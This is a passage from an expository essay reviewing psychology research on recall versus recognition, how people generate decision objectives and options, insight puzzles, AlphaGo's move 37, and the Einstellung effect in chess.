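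Recognition scores were higher, and knowing the type of test in advance made no difference to either score. The students must therefore have stored the same information for both tests, and the gap arose when they had to use it. (Preparation matters with other material. Tversky, in *Encoding Processes in Recognition and Recall*, found that people who studied pictures with words did better on whichever test they had been told to expect.)

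Guessing accounted for part of the gap, because a blind guess is right half the time on the recognition test, which has two possible digits, and one time in nine on the recall test, which has nine. The usual correction turns a raw score *p* on a test with *N* possible answers into *p* − (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1), so a raw score of 80 percent becomes 60 percent for recognition and 77.5 percent for recall. Recognition scores were still higher after this correction. But when Freund and colleagues converted the same scores to *d′*, a measure of how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, recall was higher, so both the size and the direction of recognition's advantage depended on how they allowed for guessing.

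Recall was also unusually easy in this experiment because the students knew all nine possible answers. Someone trying to recall an ordinary word has thousands to search through.

Some tests fall between recall and recognition. In *Do Recall and Recognition Lead to Different Retrieval Experiences?*, Uner and Roediger (2022) had people study five-letter words, then tested them with no letters, the first two, three or four letters, or the whole word as a cue. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of letters, so by this measure recognition is recall with the whole word as the cue.

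### Producing words and then checking them

Around 1970 several psychologists turned the intuition that recognizing is easier than recalling into what are called generate-recognize theories. Walter Kintsch in 1970 and John Anderson and Gordon Bower in 1972 published versions in which recall has two stages. A person searches her memory for candidate words and then checks whether each one was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so she only has to check it.

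To recognize a word in these experiments, a participant has to remember seeing it on the list, since everyone already knows a word like "dog". Anderson and Bower (1974), in *A propositional theory of recognition memory*, imagine a participant who remembers that her stomach was gurgling when she saw "dog". If she also knows that her stomach gurgled all through the list, she can infer that the word was on it.

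If someone thinks of 60 percent of the studied words and recognizes 80 percent of those, she recalls 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent. Recall can't exceed the share she would recognize, because she has to recognize a word to recall it. The theory also makes the stricter prediction that anyone who can recall a particular word should recognize it when she sees it.

Experiments by Anderson and Bower gave good evidence for treating the two stages as separate, because the search became more successful while the check became less so. Word frequency has a similar effect. In *Frequency Effects in Recognition and Recall*, Popov and Reder describe a well-established paradox in which people recall common words better than rare ones but recognize them worse. A two-stage theory can explain this if common words come to mind more easily but are harder to connect with one particular list.

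When people check words they have generated, they can also accept a plausible word that they never studied. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, gave people lists of words associated with a missing word, such as "bed, rest, awake" for "sleep". When recalling the lists, people wrote down the missing word 40 percent of the time.

### Words people could recall but not recognize

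Tulving had already found a problem for the stricter prediction in 1968. He had 16 people learn 48 pairs such as AIR–PORT and TOOTH–ACHE until they could supply the second word of every pair twice in a row without a mistake. He then gave them a sheet with those 48 second words and 48 others, and let them take as long as they wanted to mark the ones they had learned. On average, they found 43.4, missing nearly five words they had just recalled, and marked fewer than one wrong word.

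Tulving and Donald Thomson published a more dramatic result in 1973. Their participants carried out the two stages of the theory in writing (Hannon and Craik, 2001, *Encoding specificity revisited*).

| Step | What participants saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Study | whisky–WATER | Learned WATER, knowing that "whisky" might help later |
| Generation | lake | Wrote six related words, often including "water" |
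| Recognition | The words they had just written | Circled any they had studied |
| Cued recall | whisky | Tried to supply the studied word |

Participants recognized only 24 percent of the studied words that they had written down themselves, but they recalled 63 percent when given the original cues. Between 13 and 21 people wrote down each of the words "cold", "light", "high", "short" and "water", and none of these people recognized the word as one they had studied.

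Tulving and Thomson used the principle of encoding specificity to explain why people sometimes fail to recognize a word they can recall. A cue helps someone remember a word only if they stored the cue's information along with it. Someone who studies "water" beside "whisky" stores it as something to drink, so "whisky" helps her recall it. When she writes "water" in response to "lake", she is thinking of something to swim in, so she does not recognize it as a word from the list.

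Hannon and Craik repeated the procedure with new words and got milder results. In their first experiment, people recognized between 27 and 53 percent of the studied words they had generated, depending on the cues. Recognition was fairly good when both cues related to the word in the same way, at 46 percent when both were similar in meaning and 53 percent when both were opposites. Changing from an opposite to a similar cue lowered it to 32 percent, as encoding specificity would suggest. But changing from a similar cue to an opposite one left it at 46 percent, which they had not predicted. They suspected that a cue similar in meaning also helps people form a richer memory initially.

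### How the two-stage theory survived

Anderson and Bower replied that people remember meanings, not strings of letters. They cited an experiment in which people who had studied "strawberry jam" were less likely to recognize "jam" when it appeared in "traffic jam". Even "black" has several senses, they argued, and "train" suggests a different one from "white". On this account, the participant's check works correctly but is applied to the wrong meaning of "water".

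If this reply is right, changing the accompanying word should do little harm to memory for a word with only one meaning. Anderson, with Lynne Reder and Robert Bjork, compared common words like "black" with rare ones like "rhinoceros". Changing the accompanying word greatly impaired memory for the common words but had no statistically significant effect on memory for the rare ones. This is good support for the reply, but the reply required Anderson and Bower to add a step to recognition, in which a person gets from the word to the right meaning. Their earlier theory had assumed that this step always succeeds. They kept the distinction between recall and recognition but could no longer guarantee that recognition is never harder than recall.

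Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, found the same effect without a study list. He gave 54 students 32 surnames and asked them to circle those belonging to people who were famous before 1950. Half of the surnames belonged to such people, including common ones such as Bryan and Davis. The students then saw the famous people's first names with a short description and tried to supply the surnames. They had failed to circle 53.4 percent of the names they now recalled. This task is closer to the manager's situation than remembering a word list, because the students drew on things they had learned in ordinary life.

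The failures also follow a pattern. Tulving and Wiseman pooled 40 conditions from 12 experiments and found that one formula fitted them well. If *r* is the share of studied words that people recognize, the share of *recallable* words that they recognize is about *r* + ½(*r* − *r*²). When *r* is 0.6, the formula gives 0.72. A strict generate-recognize theory predicts 1, and the figure would be 0.6 if the two tests were unrelated. So people are only a little more likely to recognize a word if they can recall it. Muter's results for surnames fitted the same formula.

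Hanley (1984), in *Dual processes in recognition and in recognition failure*, explained the pattern by arguing that people recognize things in two ways. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, illustrates both with a passenger who sees a man on a bus. She is sure she has seen him before, which is familiarity. She then tries to work out where, and eventually realizes he is the butcher from the supermarket. Many psychologists call retrieving such circumstances recollection.

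Hanley suggested that people who learn AIR–PORT as a unit find the pair familiar, but not "port" by itself, so to recognize "port" they must first get back to "air". That is a different task from recalling "port" when given "air". His best evidence was an experiment by Fisher with pairs strongly associated in only one direction. An association from the cue to the studied word helped recall but not recognition, and one in the opposite direction helped recognition but not recall. Hanley conceded that a rival theory by Flexser and Tulving could accommodate this result, though it did not obviously predict it.

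None of these experiments shows that producing an answer is easier than recognizing it when everything else is equal, because the recall tests gave better cues. Muter's students had a first name and a description when recalling, but only a surname when recognizing. Tulving wrote that recall cannot be higher than recognition when the cues are identical, and he expected that people who saw "port" next to "air" would recognize it at least as often as they could recall it.

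### From studied words to overlooked options

People can see an option without recognizing it as an answer to their problem. The manager may have driven past the workshop every morning without connecting its sign with her machine, much as Tulving and Thomson's participants looked at "water" without connecting it with the list. But an auditor who compares the purchase with the repair sees the option and the problem together, like a participant shown both "whisky" and "water". Recognition failure therefore gives little reason to expect the auditor to miss the connection.

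Research on cues also suggests that some overlooked options are still in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had people learn lists of 12, 24 or 48 words that belonged to named categories. Those who saw the category names during the test recalled more words, especially from long lists and when each category had few words. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words people failed to recall were still in memory. A checklist of objectives may help for the same reason. It could have reminded the manager of the workshop, but only if she already knew about it, because a cue can't bring back something that was never in memory.

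Valuing an option also differs from recognizing a word. The experimenter has the list, so there is a right answer about whether a word was on it, and the participant only needs to remember whether she saw it. The manager could remember that she once had a machine repaired and still not know whether a repair was worth 3,000 this time.

A recognition test is closer to comparison than to detection because it supplies the candidate. To test detection, an experimenter could show people the words they had recalled and ask whether any were missing. This would be trivial if they knew the length of the list, since someone who studied 20 words and wrote down 14 can tell that six are missing without remembering any of them. The length would be an indirect sign, like the 3,500 that similar firms spent, but a more reliable one. The manager could not have used this kind of sign, because nobody could have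 told her how many options her list should have.

Work on the "feeling of knowing", the sense of having an answer in memory without being able to produce it, is the closest memory research comes to studying detection. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) note that most studies tested these feelings with a later recognition test, which shows whether people can pick out the answer they felt they knew. People with this feeling judge that there is something to find without having a candidate. But they start from a question, so they already know there is an answer to look for. The manager with two quotes for a new machine had no question about repairs to prompt a search.

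## Experiments in which people list their own objectives and options

An ordinary decision comes with no list for checking what a person left out. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes how Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma made such a list by giving the same problem to many people and combining their ideas. They then compared each person's list with the combined one.

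### The parking problem

Students in the experiment imagined that they represented the student body on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage. They wrote down every action that came to mind, good or bad, for as long as they liked. Others worked on a second problem, finding somewhere to live for a penniless Canadian friend who could not legally work in the United States. The results for the two problems were very similar.

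Many of the ideas differed only in detail, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, call its three levels limbs, branches and twigs. For example, finding more parking spaces without building anything is a limb, letting students park on city streets near campus is one of its branches, and naming a particular street would be a twig.

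A second set of participants judged which actions were feasible, and a third estimated the utility, or value, of the feasible ones. The best action scored 100. Gettys counted an action as good if it scored above 45, which was near the middle of the range, and says that other cut-offs lead to similar conclusions. These were the five highest-rated actions:

| Action | Rated utility | Students who thought of it |
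|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and CART, the local transit service | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Put more small-car spaces in student lots | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park at the Lloyd Noble arena and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build lots around the town and shuttle students in | 57.5 | 3% |

The typical student wrote down 11.2 actions, of which 4.4 had any positive value and about 2.5 were good. The tree contained 25 good actions. On average, students thought of only 1.2 of the ten best actions, and the high-rise car park accounted for half of that. The student newspaper was giving the car park a lot of publicity at the time, so many students had probably read about it.

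The comparison is lenient because more participants would have added more ideas to the tree. But it is also harsh, because several of the 25 good actions are very similar, such as the last two in the table, and a student who thinks of one shuttle scheme has much of the benefit of both. "Good" means only that the raters liked the idea, since nobody tried it out. However, when the researchers collected ratings from both students and people with expert knowledge of the subject in a later series, the results were virtually identical.

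About a fifth of the ideas in the first experiment were impractical or fanciful, so the students may not have been trying. The researchers therefore offered a new group up to a dollar for each action, depending on its quality. A second group got 50 cents per action regardless of quality, and a third got nothing. Students paid for quality did about as well as the unpaid group. Those paid for quantity did somewhat better, but students in these groups still typically produced only two or three good actions.

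Students already knew enough to think of many of the ideas they missed. Only 10 percent suggested painting the lines closer together because cars were smaller, although anyone who has squeezed another book onto a full shelf has used the same idea. In a further experiment, the researchers waited until students said they could think of nothing else, then gave some of them general strategies, such as finding more parking without building any, and gave others specific examples of those strategies, such as repainting the lines. The first group added 3.4 branches on average, and the second added only 1.3. Most students in the second group could not use the example of repainting the lines to think of redesigning the lot or separating cars by size.

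The manager with the broken machine might have responded in the same way. Asking her how to get a working machine without buying one might have made her think of a repair, while showing her an example of another firm's clever purchase probably would not have.

Some people do much better. Engelmann and Gettys asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good graduate students, and got an average of 32.6 ideas each. Knowing the subject well was only part of the explanation. Graduate students also did better on the problem of the Canadian friend, where they had no special expertise, covering 5.0 of the six limbs compared with 3.2 for undergraduates. They also scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for household objects. These results make it hard to argue that the researchers set an impossible standard.

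Gettys, Pliske and colleagues later published the parking studies in a journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987). In his 1983 report, Gettys had invited sceptics in other laboratories to repeat the work and cited an experiment by Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth with much the same result.

### How many ideas the students thought they had missed

At the end of the experiment with payments, the researchers asked students how many actions they had failed to think of, and how many of those were good. The median estimates were between 4.5 and 6 for all actions and between 2.5 and 3 for good ones, but a typical student had missed more than 20 good actions. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, which patients don't notice they have.

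Thinking of few ideas and underestimating how many are missing are separate failures. A student could write down two good ideas and know that there were dozens more. Gettys argues that the two failures have the same cause. People judge how much they have missed by searching their memories again, and the ideas that did not come to mind the first time still do not.

These estimates are only indirect evidence about detection. The typical student said that about three good ideas were missing from her list. She was right that it was incomplete, but every list was, so any student who said so would have been right. The medians don't show whether students who had missed more also gave higher estimates. The researchers also asked about good ideas, not better ones, and a student might have believed that all three missing ideas were worse than her best. She may have counted ideas differently too, for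 instance by treating every shuttle scheme as one idea, which could explain part of the gap between 3 and 20, though probably not most of it.

Gettys's group found similar overconfidence when people listed explanations instead of actions. Thomas Mehle described malfunctioning cars to professional mechanics and to undergraduates who knew something about cars. Both groups listed about 3.4 of an estimated 21.5 logically possible causes per problem. They also estimated the probability that their lists included the real cause. When Mehle applied these estimates to the combined list of causes, the probabilities added up to 5.04, when they should have added up to 1.

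In another experiment, students learned which courses someone had taken and estimated the chance that the person's major was one of several named subjects. The students overestimated this chance, compared with the true probabilities that the researchers took from university enrolment records. Their estimates became less extreme if they first had to think of other possible majors, or if the researchers showed them some.

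This is good support for Gettys's explanation. People judged how much was missing more accurately once they had seen some of the missing items. Without an outside sign such as a price benchmark, they seem to notice gaps largely by generating things that could fill them.

### Objectives people recognized but had not listed

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, compared how well the same people generate and recognize objectives, which are things a person wants from a decision, such as a high salary from a job. Students in Gettys's parking studies generated options instead, and those studies don't allow the same comparison because the students never had to say which of the ideas they had missed were good.

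In their first study, MBA students imagined that they were choosing a business school, as they had all recently done in reality. The study had four steps:

1. The students listed every objective that was relevant to the choice.
2. They saw a master list of 28 possible objectives and ticked the ones that were relevant to them.
3. They matched the objectives they had written down to the ones they had ticked. Bond and colleagues called a ticked objective "self-generated" if it had a match and "recognized" if it did not.
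4. They ranked their ten most important objectives.

The second study repeated this with executive MBA students, who did the ranking about a week later. The third involved a decision students were actually facing, the choice of a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
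|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school | Business school | Summer internship |
| Participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people failed to list about half of the objectives they later called relevant, including some of the most important. In the first study, 71 percent of students missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10 percent missed the top one. In the second study, the figures were 79 and 35 percent. The week's delay matters because it made people less likely to remember, and so favour, the objectives they had thought of themselves.

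In the third study, students rated each ticked objective from 1 to 9. Self-generated objectives averaged 7.4 and recognized ones 6.8. To check that students were not giving everything a high score, Bond and colleagues added a bogus objective, the chance to mentor other employees, which had not been on the master list. It averaged 2.9. They also had everyone rate improving communication skills, an objective that only five people had ticked. It averaged 4.7.

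Lack of effort is an obvious alternative explanation. Bond and colleagues argue that if laziness were to blame, the students who listed the fewest objectives should have recognized the most, but they found no such pattern. This is weak evidence, since a conscientious student may both list more objectives and tick more of them. The third study is stronger evidence against this explanation, because students who had a week to think about a decision that mattered to them did no better than students who filled in a form at a charity event.

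Keeney had seen something similar in business. In 1995 he began helping Seagate, a disk drive maker, set objectives for a new software company it was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about categories they might have neglected, such as objectives for customers, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. Each executive had mentioned between 8 and 23 of them, with an average of 14, or 36 percent. When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed it represented what the company wanted.

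The executives were well informed and had good reason to take the exercise seriously. But they approved the list as a group in a meeting, without going through it item by item as the students did. Some executives may have privately thought that a few of their colleagues' objectives didn't matter much.

### How much a ticked box proves

A recognition test includes new words to measure how often people tick things they shouldn't, but the master lists had no equivalent. Bond and colleagues introduced the bogus objective only at the rating stage, so nobody could tick it. Its low rating shows that students did not consider everything important, but it does not show how carefully they had ticked. They may have ticked some objectives simply because ticking takes little effort and few people would deny that, for example, an internship should be enjoyable.

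The researchers also wrote the master lists, although for the internship study they drew partly on what the participants had written. The longer and more finely divided a list is, the more objectives people will appear to have missed. For example, the internship list includes both "Enhances my resume" and "Improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". A student who had written only one of these might tick both, and it is debatable whether she had overlooked anything.

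The matching step allowed for this overlap, since students could match one of their own objectives to several on the list. Many matched generously. One, for example, matched an enjoyable environment to making good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues conclude that they probably understated how much people missed. This is plausible, but overlapping items would have the opposite effect from generous matching, and nobody measured the size of either effect, so the figure of one half is rough.

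People are more likely to think of the objectives that matter most to them, but not reliably enough to avoid serious omissions. In the first study, 56 percent of the objectives students ticked were ones they recognized but had not listed themselves. If importance had no influence on what came to mind, the average student would have missed about 2.8 of her top five objectives, but she actually missed 1.4.

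The larger problem is that agreeing with an objective is much easier than judging how good an option is. A student can agree that she wants to be paid well without learning anything new. To judge whether the university should improve the trolley, she needs some idea of what it would cost and how many drivers would use it. Bond and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people can recognize objectives they failed to generate, but little evidence that they can recognize the better of two unfamiliar options.

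Missing an objective does not necessarily lead to a worse choice. The omission makes no difference if the options are equally good on that objective. Someone may also forget to list "near my family" and still turn down an internship 2,000 miles away as soon as she sees the address. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions make decisions worse.

One of Gettys's experiments comes closer to a test with right answers. Undergraduates and professional curriculum advisers learned which courses a student had taken and listed the majors that student might have. A computer then suggested majors that the researchers had compiled from other people's answers, and participants could add any they found plausible. The researchers used enrolment records to calculate the probability that each person's list contained the true major. This probability rose from 48 to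 57 percent for undergraduates and from 51 to 60 percent for advisers after they saw the suggestions. A list of all but the least likely majors would have scored 91 percent.

People clearly benefited from seeing majors they had not thought of. But adding a major could never lower the score, so the experiment did not test whether people could tell good suggestions from bad ones. According to Gettys, the computer's suggestions alone would have scored as well as the people who used them.

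### Telling people that something is missing

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for ways to help people list more of their objectives. In their largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. Each student then had a second chance to add objectives, with one of six instructions. The simplest was to review the list for anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

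| Instruction | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

This result is the most informative in the section for telling detection and generation apart. The warning told students that something was missing without suggesting any objectives, so they did not have to detect the gap themselves, and most of them then found more. When students had to judge for themselves whether they had missed anything, four out of five added nothing. Students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones (averages of 7.23 and 7.28), so they were not just padding their lists.

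Many people seem to stop searching because they wrongly believe they have finished. Another possible explanation is that the students, who were doing a course assignment, did not want to write more until someone pushed them. The warning told them that their lists were incomplete, but it also said that more effort would be worthwhile and asked them to think harder. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of the encouragement, though both probably played a part.

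The researchers gave the warning to everyone, so they did not have to identify whose lists were incomplete. The warning worked because nearly everyone's list was incomplete. A firm could similarly tell its managers that people who buy new equipment often overlook a cheaper solution, though some managers would then waste time looking for one that did not exist.

The evidence on category names is more mixed. In a small study, 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives. They added another 4.5 on average when given a page divided into categories, such as personal objectives after graduating. But this was also their second attempt, which might have helped even without the categories.

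In another experiment, 158 MBA students listed their objectives only once, and one group was given categories from the start. That group listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for students who got a blank page. Yet when they saw the master list, both groups had missed an average of 7.9 relevant objectives. Bond and colleagues infer that the categories made people's lists more specific but not more complete. In the table above, people given both the warning and categories listed slightly more objectives than people given the warning alone, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Category names may help people who are already making a second attempt, but the evidence for the warning is stronger.

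A third group in the same experiment started with four sample objectives, but this backfired, and they missed an average of 10.8 relevant objectives. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, and the samples may have kept students thinking along the same lines. Gettys's students had a similar problem with specific examples of parking solutions.

Bond and colleagues also had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a master list, and asked why they had missed so many. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. To check the first explanation, the researchers sorted the objectives from the 2008 data into four categories per decision. In the first study, students had listed an average of 2.60 objectives in the category where they listed the most and 0.58 in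 the one where they listed the fewest, compared with 1.84 and 1.36 for an even spread.

This result supports the explanation less than it appears to. The researchers picked each student's best and worst categories by counting the objectives she had listed in each, so her best category would have come out above average even if she had listed objectives at random. A fair test would compare the gap between the best and worst categories with the gap expected by chance. The explanation is still believable, and it fits the students working on the parking problem who thought only of new places to build.

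### Overlooked options and the cost of missing them

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) examined the alternatives people identify for personally important decisions when the full range of desirable ones is not obvious. In the first study, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they overlooked were as good on average as the ones they identified.

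In four further studies by Siebert and Keeney, people thought of more and better alternatives when prompted with objectives. So a missing objective may keep someone from thinking of an option, even if it would not change how she ranks the options she already has. If the manager had written down that she wanted to spend as little as possible on getting production running again, and not just to find a cheap machine, she might have thought of the workshop.

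A person usually carries out only one option, so we cannot tell from equal average quality how much she loses by overlooking some. Suppose that someone has 12 worthwhile options and thinks of five, and that an option's quality has no effect on whether it comes to mind. The probability that she overlooked the best option is 7/12, or about 58 percent. But if the options' values are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100, the best of five is worth about 83 on average and the best of 12 about 92, so she loses only about nine points on average.

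The parking results look similar. Ninety-three percent of students missed the highest-rated action, so nearly all could have improved on their best idea. But 63 percent listed the second-best action, which was rated 77.5, and a committee that adopted it would have done fairly well. Having 2.5 good ideas out of 25 hurts a committee much more if it wants to combine several measures than if it will adopt only one.

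The loss is much larger when one option is far better than the rest. The manager could have collected ten more quotes for new machines, and thought of nearly every option, without finding a price close to the 3,000 the repair would have cost.

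## Expert play and insight problems, where recognizing can take the same insight

If a repaired machine would have served as well as a new one, the manager only has to hear about the workshop to see that she missed something. Many puzzles also have solutions that are easier to recognize than to find. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, a study of how close people feel to a solution as they work, uses remote-associates problems, in which the solver sees three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and has to find a fourth that forms a compound with each. This can take minutes, but anyone who hears "horse" can check it in seconds. Solutions to matchstick puzzles are also easy to check. In one, the solver has to correct IV = III + III by moving a single stick. Moving the I to the right of the V gives VI = III + III.

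Answers like these are self-proving. The puzzle states what a solution has to do, and anyone can see that the answer does it. Other options are reasoning-dependent, meaning that a judge who sees one still has to do much of the reasoning that would have led her to it. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, give a simple case, though they use it to make a different point. They contrast puzzles that take insight with questions that take only method, such as 567 times 876. The answer is 496,692, but a reader who wants to be sure of that has to multiply the numbers again. (She can catch many errors more cheaply. Since 567 is divisible by 9, the product must be too, and 496,692 passes because its digits add up to 36. But 496,683 would also pass.)

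In one insight puzzle, the task is to throw a ping-pong ball so that it stops and reverses direction without hitting anything. The answer is to throw it straight up. Someone who has been picturing a ball flying across a room has to drop that picture before the answer makes sense, even if somebody else supplies it. People report an "aha" feeling at solutions they are shown as well as at those they find themselves. *How Difficult Was It?* reviews studies that compared the two. The feeling was more common for shown solutions in one study and less common in a follow-up by the same researchers, while another team found no significant difference.

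The feeling of insight does not prove that an answer is right. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, people rated claims as slightly truer on average when the claims came with an anagram to solve (6.81 compared with 6.22), although unscrambling a word is no reason to believe a claim.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a large strip of territory underneath.

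Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports only that AlphaGo made creative moves that surprised the expert commentators. A participant in an online discussion, *What was so great about move 37*, recalls that the commentators first suspected a misclick, then said they did not understand the move, then said it was known to be bad, and finally accepted it. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied.

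AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose this move, according to Google Arts & Culture. This estimate came from a part of the program that had learned from human games which moves players tend to choose, and it didn't predict who would win. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* explains that AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search many moves ahead. The estimate gave little reason to consider the move, but AlphaGo played it because the search rated it highly.

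Fan Hui, the European champion, was unusually well placed to judge the move, because he had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and then spent months advising the team that built it. At first he did not know what to make of the move either, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board.

The commentators had the move in front of them and knew the usual alternatives, so their task was comparison, not detection or generation. Although they were strong players, they misjudged the move at first because its value depended on what would happen much later. Fan Hui needed only ten seconds to see its value, but he was a champion who had spent months watching AlphaGo.

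AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that any single move was good, since a player can make a mistake and still win. The better evidence is that the search favoured the move and that professionals came to understand why, though neither fact shows that it was the best move.

### A queen that a pawn cannot take

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) used a chess position in which White can force checkmate in three moves. White's queen first gives check, driving the black king into the corner, and then moves to a square where a black pawn seems able to capture it. This second move gives no check and looks like a blunder, but the pawn cannot legally capture the queen because it shields its own king from a white bishop. Whatever Black does, the queen gives mate on the next move.

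White can also force mate in five, with a sequence called smothered mate. After a series of checks, the queen moves next to the black king, a rook has to capture it, and White's knight mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. A beginner may think White is throwing away the queen, but competitive players learn the pattern as children and see the point immediately. So whether someone can recognize a good option without working it out can depend on what they already know.

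Recognition can save a great deal of work even when it is not easy. Suppose a player has 30 possible moves and needs to examine 1,000 later positions to value each one. Finding the best move takes 30,000 positions. If a friend points it out, comparing it with the move she had planned takes 2,000, or a fifteenth of the work. But if she can only examine 50 positions, she will fail at both. (Strong players ignore most moves without examining them, which makes the saving smaller. It also explains how they miss moves like the queen's.)

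### A good solution that hides a better one

Bilalić and his co-authors chose this position to study the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with water-jug problems. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one in which people had to measure out 20 units using jugs that held 23, 49 and 3. The short solution is 23 − 3, but people who had practised a longer method on earlier problems often used 49 − 23 − 3 − 3.

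In Luchins's experiments, more than 80 percent of participants missed the short method after practising the long one. When he then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had not practised the long method.

Bilalić and colleagues asked 34 chess experts to find the shortest win in the position with two mates. The players had unlimited time and thought aloud. They all noticed the smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter one. Those who didn't find one saw the position again with one black bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible but left the three-move mate.

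| Level | Players | Found the three-move mate | Found it once the familiar mate was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 0% | 100% |

The researchers also gave the second position to 24 weaker players. Among those rated two standard deviations above average, 63 percent found the mate, compared with 13 percent of those one standard deviation above and none of the average players. By this measure, the familiar solution made experts perform like players about three standard deviations weaker. The groups were small (the 18 percent was two players out of 11), so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists. In an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, players chose the best solution 11 percent of the time when a familiar one was available,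 compared with 69 percent when he had moved a piece to rule the familiar one out.

Players who missed the shorter mate did not give up sooner than those who found it. Both groups typically looked for seven to ten seconds.

The researchers next recorded where players looked. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, report that a new group of Candidate Masters all missed the three-move mate. These players said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. Everyone in a comparison group that saw only the second position solved it. According to Bilalić and McLeod, the group that failed had five players. When the players learned that the shorter mate had been available, one replied, "No, it is impossible", and insisted that it must have been a different problem.

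Eye movements alone cannot settle what caused the failure, because someone who keeps thinking about the smothered mate will naturally look at its squares. The stronger evidence is that players found the shorter mate once a bishop had moved. Even then the old solution seems to have got in the way. Experts who had never seen the first position solved the second in 37 seconds on average, while those who had seen it took 78. (Bilalić and McLeod give 37 seconds as the time players took to settle on the familiar mate, so one of the two accounts may have mislabelled the figure.)

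This experiment comes close to a direct test of detection, since players who had found the smothered mate still had to judge whether a shorter one existed. Every Candidate Master wrongly answered "no". Comparing the two mates would have been easy, since one took three moves and the other five, and all of these players could follow the shorter line when nothing distracted them from it. They failed to detect the better option as well as to generate it, as we would expect if they could tell that a shorter mate existed only by finding it.

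People are better at looking for alternatives when the familiar option is clearly bad. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave four problems to 17 experts and 17 novices. In one, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. The result for the good move comes from a single position, but it makes sense because a good option gives people less reason to keep looking. The 8,000 offer may have had the same effect on the manager.

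### Sensing an answer without having it

Some experiments do separate detecting that a solution exists from generating it. In 1990 Kenneth Bowers and his colleagues showed people sets of three words and asked whether a fourth word linked them. *A fluency-affect intuition model* (Topolinski, 2009) gives the examples of "milk", "cloud" and "rabbit", which "white" links, and "dream", "ball" and "book", which have no linking word. People can tell the two kinds of set apart better than chance before they find the linking word, even with only two seconds to decide.

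This differs from the feeling of knowing that memory researchers study, because the participants had never learned that "white" was the answer to "milk, cloud, rabbit".

The hunches are real but weak. In *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, a brain-imaging study, people correctly said that a link existed for about 75 percent of the sets that had one. They believed they knew the word for 31 percent and had only a hunch for 43 percent. They correctly rejected only 51 percent of the sets without a link. Excluding the sets people thought they had solved, they accepted about 63 percent of those with a link (43 out of 69) and up to 49 percent of those without. If the two kinds are equally common, a hunch that a link exists is right only about 56 percent of the time, or slightly more if people also thought they had solved some of the sets without a link.

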